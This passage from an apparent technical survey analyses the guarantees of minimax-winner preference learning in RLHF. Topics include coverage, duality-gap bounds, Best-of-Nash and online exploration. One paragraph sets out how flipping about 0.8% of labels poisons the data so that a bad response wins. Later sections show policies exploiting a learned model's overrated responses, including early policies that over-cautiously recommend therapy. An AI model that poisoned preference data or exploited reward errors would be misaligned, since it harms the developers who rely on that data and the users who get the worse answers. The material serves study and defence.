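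The shortfall can be larger even when the model predicts every majority correctly. Suppose a beats b 90% of the time, b beats c 51% of the time, and c beats a 51% of the time, but the model predicts 51%, 51% and 90%. The model's minimax winner then plays b 95% of the time and loses to a 88% of the time. The exception is when there is a Condorcet winner, which remains the only minimax winner as long as the model gets every majority involving it right.

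Low accuracy is just as hard to interpret. If 60% of people prefer the more popular response in every pair, a perfect model agrees with only 60% of individual labels. Ye and colleagues take the roughly 70% accuracy of Bradley–Terry models in practice as a sign that these models struggle with complicated preferences. They may be right, but disagreement among annotators would produce the same figure.

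A better test asks two people, chosen independently, to compare the same pair. Let o₁ and o₂ be 1 if the respective person prefers the first response and 0 otherwise. Then

E[(o₁ − P̂)(o₂ − P̂)] = (P* − P̂)²,

and the average of this product over many test pairs estimates the mean squared error. A single label per pair is not enough, because the expected value of (o − P̂)² also includes P*(1 − P*), the disagreement among people. The test does need a lot of labels. For win rates near one half, 62,500 pairs with two labels each give a standard error of about 0.001, when the quantity of interest is 0.0025 for a root mean squared error of 0.05. The result also applies only to the kind of pairs in the test and the kind of people who labelled them.

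### Errors in the labels themselves

Some labelling mistakes don't change the minimax winners. Suppose every annotator has a 10% chance of clicking on the response they like less, whatever the pair. A true win rate of 90% then appears as 82%, and every margin over 50% shrinks to 0.8 times its true size. The model fitted to these labels is wrong by up to 0.1, but it has the same minimax winners as P*, because scaling all margins by the same positive number doesn't change which policies win at least half the time against every other policy.

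When mistakes favor particular responses, a small number of them can make a bad response win. In the table of 100 responses with equally many comparisons per pair, suppose one response loses to each of the others with probability 0.9. Its 99 pairs account for 2% of the labels. An attacker who changes slightly more than 40% of the labels on those pairs from losses to wins has altered just over 0.8% of the dataset. The bad response then beats every other response in the estimated table and becomes its only winner, with a true shortfall of 0.4. Collecting more labels does not prevent this if the attacker can alter the same share of them.

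Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2026), in *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback*, design algorithms to withstand an attacker of this kind, who sees the whole dataset and may rewrite a fixed share of it. They assume that preferences follow Bradley–Terry scores that are linear in known features, so clean labels on some comparisons help identify corrupted labels on others. Their bounds on the distance from equilibrium contain a term that shrinks with more data, plus a corruption term that remains however much data is collected. The corruption term is roughly proportional to the corrupted share if the data cover every direction in the feature space. If the data cover only an equilibrium and one player's departures from it, the term grows with the square root of the share. For a 1% share, the square root is 0.1, before constants.

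Honest, careful labels can still give the wrong ε if the labelers are unrepresentative. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a company whose chatbot advises students on college admissions and learns from its customers' preferences. Most of the customers have high incomes and prefer other content to information about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college, so the chatbot learns to omit that information.

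Suppose 90% of low-income students and 30% of the others prefer an answer that mentions the grant. If the company wants to give both groups equal weight, P* is 0.6. But if only a fifth of the people giving feedback have low incomes, the share of labels favoring the mention converges to 0.42. The error of 0.18 remains however many customers respond, and the model's winner omits the grant and loses to the answer that mentions it 60% of the time in the target population. Testing the model on more customers drawn from the same pool would not reveal the problem. If the company records income, it can give the low-income students' labels more weight, provided that enough of them took part.

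## When only the average error is known

In this section, ε denotes the root mean squared error of P̂ on two responses drawn independently from the data policy μ, rather than the largest error on any pair. The learned winner and its strongest opponent may produce pairs quite different from those drawn from μ, so the winner's shortfall can be much larger than ε.

### From the data policy to the two players

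For any two policies π and π', the error in the predicted win rate satisfies

|P̂(π ≻ π') − P*(π ≻ π')| ≤ ε√(C(π)C(π')),

where C(π) is the coverage coefficient. To prove it, write Δ(y, y') for the model's error on a pair.

1. The error in the win rate is at most the average of |Δ(y, y')|, with y drawn from π and y' from π'.
2. The same average can be taken over draws from μ if each term gets the weight (π(y)/μ(y)) × (π'(y')/μ(y')).
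3. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the expected product of two quantities is at most the product of their root mean squares. One quantity is |Δ|, whose root mean square is ε. The other is the weight.
4. The two draws are independent, so the mean square of the weight is the mean square of π(y)/μ(y) times that of π'(y')/μ(y'). Under μ, the first of these is the sum of π(y)²/μ(y), which is C(π), and the second is C(π').

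Now let π̂ be a minimax winner of P̂. It wins at least half the time against π' under P̂, so under P* it wins at least 1/2 − ε√(C(π̂)C(π')) of the time. Write C, with no policy in brackets, for the largest coefficient of any policy, which is 1 divided by the probability of the rarest response. Then

shortfall(π̂) ≤ ε√(C(π̂)C) ≤ εC.

A developer who knows μ can compute C(π̂), which may be far below C. Suppose μ produces one response half the time and its rarest response once in 10,000 samples. If π̂ always gives the common response, C(π̂) is 2 and the shortfall is at most 141ε, compared with 10,000ε from the cruder bound. But π̂ is not restricted to common responses, and it can easily include a rare response that the model scores too highly.

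The guarantee is strongest against the data policy μ, whose coefficient is 1. The learned winner beats μ at least 1/2 − ε√C(π̂) of the time, which is 40% if ε is 0.01 and C(π̂) is 100. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* has a similar inequality for differences between the scores of two responses. There too, one response comes from the reference policy, and only the other policy's coefficient appears.

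Skew symmetry improves the constant in εC. A pair with error Δ enters the average twice, once in each order, so it contributes 2μ(y)μ(y')Δ² to ε². No pair can contribute more than the total, and therefore

|Δ(y, y')| ≤ ε/√(2μ(y)μ(y')) ≤ εC/√2.

This bound holds for every pair, so the earlier proof for a fixed maximum error applies. The shortfall is at most εC/√2, and the duality gap is at most √2εC.

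A near tie comes arbitrarily close to this limit. Take 100 equally likely responses and ε = 0.002, and suppose P̂ is exact except on one pair. Its estimate of the probability that a beats b is 50.1%, when the true figure is 36%, and it correctly has a beating every other response. The learned winner always plays a, so its shortfall is 0.14, or 70 times ε.

### Best-of-Nash and Nash Mirror Descent

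The minimax winner over all possible responses can't be computed when there are too many to list, so Hosseini and colleagues compute one over a sample. Their Best-of-Nash algorithm draws N responses from the base policy (μ here), queries P̂ on every pair, and solves a linear program for the minimax winner among the N responses. The name comes from Best-of-N, the common method of drawing N responses and returning the one with the highest score.

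Their theorem states that for any prompt, if

N ≥ 4 ln(2/ε) × C,

the duality gap of Best-of-Nash under P* is at most 3εC. The opponent may use any response, including ones that the algorithm didn't draw. The policy in the theorem includes the randomness of the sample, so it describes what a user gets from running the whole procedure once.

The paper's proof constructs a stand-in for the strongest opponent out of the sampled responses. A shorter argument also works:

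1. Every response has probability at least 1/C, so there are at most C responses.
2. The N draws miss a given response with probability at most exp(−N/C), which is at most (ε/2)⁴. They miss at least one response with probability at most Cε⁴/16.
3. If they miss none, the algorithm returns an ordinary winner of P̂, whose gap is at most 2εC. Otherwise the gap is at most 1.
4. The gap is convex in the policy, so averaging over samples gives at most 2εC + Cε⁴/16, which is less than 3εC.

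The required sample is therefore so large that it almost certainly contains every response. With 100 equally likely responses and ε = 0.001, the theorem requires 3,041 draws, about 30 per response. The gap is then at most 0.3, which guarantees a win rate of at least 35%.

Solving the linear program takes time proportional to about N^3.5. The second algorithm, Nash Mirror Descent, replaces it with repeated play. It starts with equal weights on the sampled responses. In each round, it computes every response's predicted win rate against the current policy and multiplies the response's weight by the exponential of half that win rate. To form the next policy, it applies the same multiplier to the updated weights once more, on the assumption that the next round's win rates will be similar. It outputs the average policy over all rounds.

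With the same N and about (2 ln N + 1/2)/(εC) rounds, the gap is at most 5εC. The constant is larger mostly because the solver stops before it has fully converged. In the example with 3,041 draws, the algorithm needs 166 rounds and guarantees a win rate of 25%.

### One flipped pair

Hosseini and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can improve on the order of εC in general. Their example has K equally likely responses, so C = K, and a model in which y₁ beats every other response by a margin δ and the others all tie. The true preference relation is one of two that differ from the model only on the pair y₁ and y₂.

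| | Margin of y₁ over y₂ | Best response |
|---|---|---|
| Model P̂ | δ | y₁ |
| World A | 3δ | y₁ |
| World B | −δ | y₂ |

The model's error on this pair is 2δ in both worlds, so ε² = 2(2δ)²/K² and δ = εK/(2√2). The algorithm has access only to P̂, so it must choose the same policy in both worlds. Let p be the probability that this policy gives y₁.

In world A, y₁ beats every other response by at least δ, so it beats the policy by at least (1 − p)δ. In world B, y₂ beats y₁ by δ and ties with the rest, so it beats the policy by pδ. The duality gap is twice the margin of the strongest opponent, which makes it at least 2(1 − p)δ in world A and at least 2pδ in world B. One of these is at least δ whatever p is, so in one of the worlds

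duality gap ≥ δ = εC/(2√2) ≈ 0.35εC.

The upper bound for Best-of-Nash has the same rate as the lower bound, but its constant is about 8.5 times as large, which leaves a wide range for the actual guarantee. The learned winner has p = 1, which gives no gap in world A and a gap of 2δ in world B, twice the lower bound.

The construction requires ε ≤ √2/(3K) so that all the probabilities stay between 0 and 1. With K = 100 responses, the limit is 0.0047, and the lower bound on the gap at that limit is 1/6. So if a developer knows only that ε is at most 0.0047, no method that relies on P̂ alone can guarantee a win rate above 41.7%.

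The damage comes from putting the whole error on one pair. *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty* (Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) uses a single error budget, summed over all pairs. An adversary could put that whole budget on one pair too, although the budget doesn't give rare pairs less weight.

### Why scores need less coverage

The corresponding problem with scores has a better rate. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) studies a reward model whose root mean squared error is ε on responses from the base policy. The paper proves that its algorithm's expected true reward falls short of that of any policy π* by at most a constant times ε√C(π*). No algorithm can improve on this bound by more than a constant factor.

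Ordinary Best-of-N doesn't achieve this rate. A larger N makes the sample more likely to contain a good response, but also more likely to contain a rare response whose score is much too high. Even with the best choice of N, the guaranteed loss is of order (C(π*)ε²)^(1/3), up to a logarithmic factor. The algorithm of Huang and colleagues avoids the problem by penalizing chi-squared divergence from the base policy.

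If the coverage coefficient is 100 and ε is 0.001, and we ignore constants, the loss is 0.01 at the optimal rate for scores, about 0.05 for Best-of-N, and 0.1 for general preferences. The first two are losses in reward and the third is a loss in win rate, but we can still compare how they depend on coverage.

Part of the difference is that an average over pairs can be small despite a larger individual error than an average over single responses would allow. With 100 equally likely responses, a root mean squared error of 0.01 allows one score to be wrong by 0.1, because that response is 1% of the data. The same root mean squared error over pairs allows one pair to be wrong by 0.71, because that pair, counted in both orders, is only 0.02% of the draws.

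The two guarantees also differ in which policies μ must cover. The guarantee for scores depends only on how well μ covers the policy chosen for comparison, so rare responses don't weaken it if that coverage is good. The guarantee for a minimax winner must hold against every response, including the one that μ covers worst.

### From a hundred responses to long texts

For 100 equally likely responses, C is 100. The duality gap is at most 1, so the Best-of-Nash bound of 3εC is informative only if ε is below 0.0033. A model that reverses a single preference that is certain in the population, and is exact on the other 4,949 pairs, already exceeds this limit, with an ε of 0.014.

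The table below shows the guaranteed win rates for several values of ε. The number of comparisons comes from the maximum-likelihood bound in the previous section, with a million candidate models and 95% confidence.

| ε | Comparisons | Win rate from a gap of 3εC | Win rate from a gap of √2εC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 13,450 | none | none |
| 0.01 | 336,000 | none | none |
| 0.005 | 1.3 million | none | 15% |
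| 0.002 | 8.4 million | 20% | 36% |
| 0.001 | 33.6 million | 35% | 43% |

A guarantee of 45% would take about 67 million comparisons even with the better constant. Estimating each of the 4,950 win rates separately gives the same guarantee with about 12 million. Fitting a model still makes sense when most pairs have no labels, but for a small set of responses, going through an average error and then assuming the worst about where it lies wastes comparisons.

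The bound can also guarantee nothing when the policy is reasonably good. With 100 comparisons of each pair, the root mean squared error is typically 0.05 or less, and taking ε = 0.05 makes 3εC equal to 15. Hoeffding's inequality, applied to the same half a million labels, bounds the error on every pair by 0.25 with 95% confidence, which guarantees a win rate of at least 25%. The average-error bound is much weaker because it allows for all the error being on one pair, which is very unlikely when the errors are independent.

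Language models have far more than 100 possible responses. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measure a model's branching factor, the effective number of choices it has at each token. Raising the branching factor to the power of the text's length in tokens gives the effective number of texts. For Llama-3-70B-Instruct on science and mathematics exam questions, the branching factor is 1.28, which implies about 5 × 10¹⁰ texts of 100 tokens. For a less heavily trained model writing stories, it is 2.35, which implies about 10³⁷ texts of that length.

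The rarest text is at most as likely as these averages imply, so C is at least as large as the effective number of texts. With C = 5 × 10¹⁰, the Best-of-Nash bound would need ε below about 6 × 10⁻¹² and more than five trillion draws. In practice C may even be infinite, because developers often exclude the least likely tokens during sampling, as Yang and colleagues do. A text that contains an excluded token then has probability zero under μ.

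A useful bound for long texts therefore has to restrict the opponents. If every allowed opponent has a coefficient of at most B, the shortfall against them is at most ε√(C(π̂)B). With ε = 0.01, C(π̂) = 10 and B = 40, this guarantees a win rate of at least 30%. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* proves a related bound for an algorithm that penalizes distance from the reference policy. For any limit on the opponents' chi-squared divergence, the gap is at most a statistical error proportional to that limit plus the extra win rate that the best unrestricted opponent achieves over the best restricted one. The guarantee is good if some well-covered opponent is almost as strong as the strongest.

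Coverage is hard to maintain over long texts, even for policies that stay close to μ. A coefficient of 1.05 at every token compounds to 132 after 100 tokens and about 4 × 10¹⁰ after 500. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studies a measure that is less sensitive to length. It is the probability that a response drawn from π is at least M times as likely under π as under the other model, where M is a chosen threshold. In the paper's experiments on a graph reasoning task, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the data and the trained model grew in proportion to sequence length, but this probability did not.

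The change of measure has a version that uses such a threshold. Let t be the probability that π draws a response at least M times as likely under π as under μ, and define t' in the same way for π'. On all other responses the ratios are below M, so the total error in the win rate is at most

εM + t + t'.

With ε = 0.005, M = 20 and t = t' = 0.03, the error is at most 0.16, even if a few extremely rare responses make both coverage coefficients very large. This bound is useful when the opponent is another language model that spreads its probability widely, but not when the opponent always gives the same rare response, because t' is then 1.

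### What the experiments measured

Hosseini and colleagues tested both algorithms on 100 prompts from each of three datasets, covering summarization, helpfulness and instruction following. They drew 64 responses per prompt from a fine-tuned Llama 3 model and used a separate Llama 3 preference model as P̂. A third model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, compared each output with a reference answer from the dataset. They gave it each pair in both orders and counted a draw, worth half a win, if its verdicts disagreed.

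| Dataset | Base model | Best-of-Nash | Nash Mirror Descent | Highest average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TLDR | 62.9% | 73.5% | 73.1% | 72.5% |
| HelpSteer2 | 44.1% | 68.8% | 67.8% | 67.9% |
| UltraFeedback | 23.9% | 48.8% | 46.7% | 45.7% |

The last column shows a simpler method that returns the sampled response with the highest average predicted win rate against the others. It does almost as well because in 73.8% of the samples that response beat every other one under P̂, so it was also the minimax winner. The methods can differ on the remaining samples, but with only 100 prompts per dataset, gaps of one to three points are weak evidence that computing the equilibrium helps.

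The large improvement over the base model shows that P̂ is useful for selecting responses. The bound on the duality gap concerns the strongest opponent, so this result doesn't test it. A policy can win 73.5% of the time against a reference answer and still lose every time to some other response. The verdicts also come from DeepSeek's model, which may share errors with P̂ and may have different preferences from the target population.

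The experiments are also far outside the conditions under which the theorem is informative, so the bound neither predicts their results nor conflicts with them. With 64 draws, the requirement on N and the requirement that 3εC be below 1 can both hold only if there are four or fewer possible responses.

### When the average also runs over prompts

Hosseini and colleagues define ε and C separately for each prompt, so their guarantee also applies to each prompt separately. A developer who trains one model on many prompts usually knows only the average error across them. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* therefore defines the minimax winner by its average win rate over prompts. If the opponent may choose its response separately for each prompt, the shortfall in average win rate equals the average of the per-prompt shortfalls.

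Suppose the model fails completely on 1% of prompts. On those, the learned policy loses every time to some response, while on the other 99% it is a true minimax winner. Its average shortfall is only 0.005, which guarantees an average win rate of 49.5%, but its shortfall on the affected prompts is 0.5. If those prompts are all medical questions, the good average doesn't help the people who ask them. An average shortfall of 0.005 does rule out a shortfall of 0.5 on more than 1% of prompts, or of 0.1 on more than 5%.

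The model's own error can be just as uneven. If its predictions are off by 0.5 on every pair for 1% of prompts and exact for the rest, its root mean squared error over all prompts is about 0.05. A model that is off by 0.05 on every pair for every prompt has the same root mean squared error, but its winner's shortfall is at most 0.05 on each prompt.

Over many prompts, the change of measure involves the square root of the average of C(π)C(π'), which can be much larger than the two average coverage coefficients suggest. If both coefficients are 100 on 1% of prompts and 1 on the rest, each averages about 2 but their product averages about 101, so the error in the win rate can be 10ε, not 2ε.

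Existing benchmarks give some idea of how much reward models' accuracy varies between kinds of prompts. In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) tested 24 reward models on prompts written so that only one of four differently styled responses fits. The model with the highest pairwise accuracy averaged 70%, with 73% on chat and safety prompts but 66% on reasoning prompts. No model picked the right response out of all four more than 49.3% of the time, since one wrong comparison is enough to make the choice wrong. These accuracies come from artificial prompts, so they can't be converted into values of ε.

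A developer can estimate the error separately for each group of prompts, but the groups that matter may be small. The two-label test described earlier needs about 62,500 pairs. If a group makes up 1% of prompts, a random test set would need about 6.25 million pairs to include that many from the group. To avoid collecting so many, the developer would have to identify the group in advance and sample test pairs from it directly.

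## How the learned winner moves towards the model's errors

The average error is measured on pairs drawn from the data policy μ, but the learned winner π̂ plays whichever responses do well under the learned model P̂. A response can do well under P̂ because people like it or because P̂ overrates it. π̂ therefore tends to play overrated responses more often than μ does, so the error measured before optimization understates the error afterwards.

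### One overrated response in a thousand

Suppose μ produces 1,000 responses equally often. One of them, z, truly loses every comparison, but the model predicts that it wins them all. The model is exact on every pair without z. Only 999 of the 499,500 pairs include z, so the model is right on 99.8% of all pairs. Under P̂, z beats every other response, so it is the only minimax winner and π̂ always plays it. The true win rate of π̂ against any other response is therefore 0, and its shortfall is 0.5, the largest possible.

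The mean absolute error over pairs is 0.002. An error of 0.002 on every pair has the same mean, but then the shortfall is at most 0.002. (The root mean squared error in the example is 0.045, far too large for the coverage inequality to guarantee anything with 1,000 responses.)

A test set drawn from μ would hardly show the problem, since only about two test pairs in a thousand include z. The measured error depends on where the two responses come from:

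| Source of the two responses | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|
| both from μ | 0.002 |
| one from π̂, one from μ | 0.999 |
| both from π̂ | 0 |

The last figure is zero because π̂ outputs only z, and any skew-symmetric model correctly predicts that z ties with itself. A developer who tested the model only on pairs of π̂'s outputs would find no error.

Selection also happens when all the errors are small and random. Suppose 1,000 responses have true qualities drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.03, and the margin between two responses is the difference in their qualities. The model estimates each quality with an independent normal error of the same standard deviation, and π̂ plays the response with the highest estimate. On average, the model predicts that this response beats a typical one 63.8% of the time, but it actually does so 56.9% of the time, so half of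 the predicted lead is error. The shortfall is the margin by which the truly best response beats the one π̂ plays, which averages about 0.028.

### Underrated responses

Now suppose the model's only error concerns a response u, which truly beats the other 999 responses but loses to all of them under P̂. π̂ therefore never plays u and truly loses to it every time, so its shortfall is again 0.5. The average error is also the same as in the example with z.

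π̂ still wins at least half the time against each of the other 999 responses, so it wins at least 49.95% of the time against μ. The policy that always plays z beats μ only 0.05% of the time.

An underrated response lowers the guarantee only as an opponent whose strength the model underestimates, and only if it truly beats π̂ more than half the time. If the model predicts that a response beats π̂ 10% of the time and the true rate is 40%, the guarantee is unaffected.

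Detecting the two errors also requires different evidence. Comparing π̂'s outputs with other responses soon shows that z is bad, because π̂ plays z all the time, but it shows that u is good only if those responses include u.

### The error that has to be small

The learned winner π̂ has a weaker guarantee only if the model overestimates its win rate. Let b be the strongest opponent of π̂ under P*. The shortfall is at most the model's overestimate of π̂'s win rate against b.

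*Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2026) starts its analysis from the same bound, in a game that also penalizes distance from a reference policy. The penalties don't depend on the preference model, so they cancel. If the one error that appears in the bound is small, the shortfall is small, however wrong the model is about everything else.

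Neither policy is known before training, because π̂ depends on the fitted model and b depends on both π̂ and P*. After training, the developer has π̂ but still has to find b, and searching with P̂ may miss it, as the example with u shows.

### How far trained models move

Ye and colleagues (2024) give two figures for the distance between policies. During training, the probability of a response under the new policy divided by its probability under the starting model averages more than e²⁵, or about 7 × 10¹⁰. They took this figure from *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). They also measured an average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of 456.4 between the 7-billion-parameter and 2-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma model on 15,000 prompts.

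What Bai and colleagues plot is the square root of the KL divergence, and they write that the divergence itself is typically below 100. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of the probability ratio, so e²⁵ is best read as a geometric mean. The ordinary mean is larger. By Jensen's inequality,

C(π) ≥ exp(KL(π ‖ μ)),

so a divergence of 25 from the data policy implies a coverage coefficient of at least 7 × 10¹⁰. A divergence of 456 implies at least 10¹⁹⁸. The Gemma figure compares two separate models, not one model before and after training, so it is relevant to a developer who reuses comparisons of another model's outputs.

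Newer sources suggest that policies still move far, but they don't give a comparable measurement. *DAPO* (2025), which describes a system for training reasoning models, drops the KL penalty because the model "can diverge significantly from the initial model" during this training. The reward is a rule that checks the final answer, so this drift doesn't expose the model to a preference model's errors. Nan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, do train on preferences, with KL coefficients of 0.0025 or less. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, prove that the regularized winner with coefficient β can make a response at most e^(1/β) times as likely as the reference policy does. For β = 0.0025 this limit is e⁴⁰⁰, which is too large to constrain the policy in practice.

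Bai and colleagues also found direct evidence that the model's error grows as the policy moves. They split their comparisons into two halves and fitted a preference model to each, which in their case gave each response a single score. They then trained policies against the first model and evaluated them with the second. The two models' scores agreed early in training, but later the second model's were consistently lower. This gap may understate the error, since both models can overrate the same responses. Some of their early policies recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues attribute this to optimizing too hard for harmlessness, since a policy can score well on harmlessness by giving the same cautious answer every time.

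### Comparing the current policy's outputs and refitting

The obvious remedy is to collect labels where the policy has gone:

1. Fit P̂ to all the comparisons collected so far.
2. Compute its winner π̂.
3. Draw one response from π̂ and another from some comparison policy, and ask people which they prefer.
4. Add the labels to the data and return to step 1.

In the example with z, suppose the developer only has to decide between P* and the wrong model. A single comparison of z with a different response is enough to decide. If both responses are drawn from μ, getting such a comparison takes about 500 tries on average. If one is drawn from π̂ and the other from μ, it takes one. If both are drawn from π̂, z is never compared with a different response.

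Bai and colleagues tested whether fresh comparisons help by training two policies in the same way, each on about 44,000 comparisons. One dataset came mostly from early models. The other was split equally among comparisons from that source, from models that returned the best of several samples, and from policies trained in earlier rounds. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixed dataset. Because the datasets were the same size, this result can't be due to the extra labels an online method collects. Training tends to narrow a policy's outputs, so they collected data from several snapshots of the policy at once to keep the comparisons varied.

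Reweighting old labels is cheaper than collecting new ones. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) studies a scalar reward model that can't represent the true preferences exactly. Even with unlimited data from the starting policy, the reward model that fits that data best is generally not the one that best fits the later policy's outputs. The paper's method weights each old comparison by how much more likely the current policy is than the starting policy to produce those two responses, and refits the reward model periodically. It beat standard training on a summarization task and a chatbot task.

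Reweighting works only while the policy is close to μ. The weight of a pair is the product of two probability ratios, so its mean square under μ is C(π)². By the usual rule for effective sample size, n old comparisons are then about as informative as n/C(π)² fresh ones, or 1% of n when C(π) is 10. Ackermann and colleagues mention flattening the weights, which reduces the variance but adds some bias. No choice of weights can add information about responses missing from the old data.

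In many online experiments the annotator is another AI model, so refitting moves P̂ towards that model's preferences rather than the target population's.

### Online guarantees for general preferences

The results in the table below allow cyclic preferences. They are all for the KL-regularized game, so "shortfall" here includes the penalties and is a weaker guide to the ordinary win rate when the penalty is strong. T is the number of rounds and η = 1/β, so a large η means weak regularization. N is the number of candidate preference relations, and d measures the complexity of the model class. The rates omit constants and some logarithmic factors.

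| Work | Source of the second response | Guarantee | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues | the policy with the most uncertain result against π̂ | shortfall ε in some round, after d² log(N)/ε² labels | P* is among the N candidates |
| Wu and colleagues | reference policy | total shortfall e^η d log(NT) | P* is among the N candidates |
| Lee and colleagues | a fixed exploration policy | total shortfall η(log T)² or √T, whichever is smaller, times a factor for the features | known features, which the exploration policy covers in every direction |
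| Nan and colleagues, ENPO | an explorer policy | total gap √T | finite policy class that contains the winner and almost every update |
| Nan and colleagues, BENPO | the most uncertain response to each prompt | total gap ηd log(NT) | P* is among the N candidates |

A total of √T over T rounds is an average of 1/√T. Ignoring the other factors, bringing the average down to 0.01 takes 10,000 rounds if the total is √T and about 650 if it is log T.

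In the algorithm of Ye and colleagues, the first response comes from the current winner and the second from a policy called the enhancer. The algorithm chooses the enhancer to maximize a ratio. The numerator is how much some candidate model could differ from P̂ on the current winner's win rate against the enhancer. The denominator is how much the two models differ on the pairs already labelled. A large ratio means that the existing labels do little to determine the winner's win rate against this opponent. In the example with u, the enhancer would play u if the labels so far left its quality uncertain.

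The eluder coefficient, d in the bound, limits how often such surprises can occur. Suppose the model overrates 50 responses as badly as z, and labels on one give no information about the others. Refitting corrects the first, the winner moves to the second, and this can repeat for 50 rounds. A small eluder coefficient rules that out, but the coefficient can be very large for a flexible class such as neural networks. Even with a coefficient of 10 and a million candidates, the theorem requires 20 rounds and about 59 million labels for ε = 0.05 with 95% confidence. It also guarantees only that one of the 20 policies is good, so the developer still has to find out which one.

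The practical version replaces the enhancer with the best of four samples from the current policy. After three rounds, it won 78% of comparisons against the same kind of policy trained on a fixed dataset. The experiment used a separate preference model as P*. That model may also have picked the best of the four samples, in which case some of the gain could come from extra queries.

Wu and colleagues don't use an enhancer and instead draw the second response in each pair from the reference policy. This works because a regularized winner can make a response at most e^η times as likely as the reference policy does, so the reference policy eventually produces every response the winner is likely to give. The drawback is a factor of e^η in the bound, which is 2.7 for η = 1 and about 22,000 for η = 10.

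The logarithmic rates are possible because, with regularization, the shortfall can be proportional to the square of the model's error. Lee and colleagues prove this for any penalty that is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards at least as fast as some quadratic. Let X be the shortfall of π̂, D its distance from the strongest opponent, and e the model's error on π̂'s responses. Up to constants and a smaller term:

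1. The model makes no error when π̂ plays itself, by skew symmetry, so its error against an opponent at distance D is at most eD. Therefore X ≤ eD.
2. Because of the penalty's curvature, the strongest opponent's advantage over π̂ is at least D²/η. Therefore D ≤ √(ηX).
3. Together these give X ≤ e√(ηX), and so X ≤ ηe².

With η = 10 and e = 0.01, the bound is 0.001 instead of 0.01. The error e has to hold for any opponent, and Lee and colleagues ensure this by assuming that each win rate depends on a fixed matrix applied to the known features of the two responses. Their exploration policy then needs to cover only the directions of the feature space, not every response. This replaces exp(η) with a factor that grows at least as fast as the fifth power of the number of features. For ten features, that fifth power is 100,000.

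### When the policy only meets itself

Many practical methods draw both responses from the current policy, which keeps changing, so it could in principle find its own way to the informative responses. Nan and colleagues prove that it may not. They study INPO, an existing method of this kind, and construct a game where its duality gap stays above a constant in every round, with probability at least 1 − δ, as long as

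4n(T + 1) ≤ δe^(1/(4β)),

where n is the number of samples per round. For β = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this covers every run of up to about 900 million samples. For β = 0.1 the right-hand side is below 1 and the result is empty, so the danger is specific to weak regularization.

Their algorithm ENPO adds an explorer, which they choose much as Ye and colleagues choose the enhancer, and a term that keeps each new policy close to the last one. It estimates the win rates of sampled responses against the current policy directly from labels, without fitting a preference model. The theorem removes the exponential factor, but the number of labels per round grows with the cube of the round number. If we ignore constants, reaching an average gap of 0.1 takes 100 rounds and about 26 million labels in total. BENPO has the better rate in the table, but it has to fit a preference model and solve the game in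 every round.

Nan and colleagues also tested a simplified version, DENPO, on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. At INPO's default settings the two methods were about equal, with win rates of 53.7% for INPO and 52.0% for DENPO on one version of the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark. With one eighth of the default inverse step size and a quarter of the default KL coefficient, INPO fell to 30.2%, below the untrained model's 34.8%, while DENPO rose to 58.3%. This fits the theory, though DENPO's stabilizing term may have contributed as much as its exploration. The training labels came from a scalar reward model, so the experiment doesn't show how either method handles cyclic preferences.

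### Coverage gained from on-policy data with a scalar reward

Sampling from the current policy has a stronger guarantee when preferences depend only on a score for each response. In *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) assume Bradley–Terry preferences and a policy class that contains the target policy and has log-probabilities linear in known features. If the first batch is large enough, the updated policy is closer to the target and covers it better. The next batch is then more informative, and the error shrinks geometrically each round.

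Let C be the feature-based coverage coefficient and R the radius of the set of allowed parameters. To estimate the target's parameters to within ε, a learner restricted to the starting policy's outputs needs on the order of C/ε² comparisons in the worst case. The on-policy learner needs about R²/ε² or C log(R/ε), whichever is larger. With C = 1,000, R = 5 and ε = 0.1, and ignoring constants, the restricted learner needs 100,000 comparisons and the on-policy learner about 3,900. The on-policy bound doesn't multiply C by 1/ε², but each batch still has to be at least as large as C, which can be exponential in R.

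Kim and colleagues also give a design that avoids C and for which two rounds are enough. It draws half of each batch from the current policy and half from a fixed distribution, computed before training, that spreads comparisons over the feature space.

These results don't apply to a minimax winner, which also needs coverage of its opponents. The strongest opponent may be a response that neither the learned winner nor the true winner plays, and moving closer to the true winner doesn't produce comparisons with that response.

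Cyclic preferences can also make training unstable. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) analyzes repeated updates with Identity Preference Optimization, which trains a policy to beat the policy that supplied the comparisons. The paper proves that if the updates are aggressive and most samples come from the current policy, the policy can oscillate indefinitely under cyclic preferences. When preferences follow a strong enough order, it can collapse onto a few responses instead.

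A simple example reproduces the oscillation. Suppose a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each 90% of the time, and the current policy always plays a. With weak regularization towards a uniform reference policy, the next policy plays c almost always, the one after that plays b, and the third returns to a. More labels would not stop the oscillation, because this example already uses the exact preferences. Solving the whole game at each round would stop it, because the minimax winner plays all three responses equally often and no update against it favors any of them.

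## Comparisons that the data do not contain

A developer who can still question annotators can ask for any missing comparison, but with a fixed dataset, some pairs may stay unlabelled. Data that cover the true minimax winner may not be enough to find it, because a response that appears nowhere in the data can determine which of the covered responses is the winner.

### An unseen response decides between two tied ones

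Suppose there are three possible responses, a, b and d. The data policy produces a and b with equal probability and never produces d. Annotators have compared a with b arbitrarily many times, and the result is a tie. Two preference relations fit these data equally well.

| | a against b | a against d | b against d |
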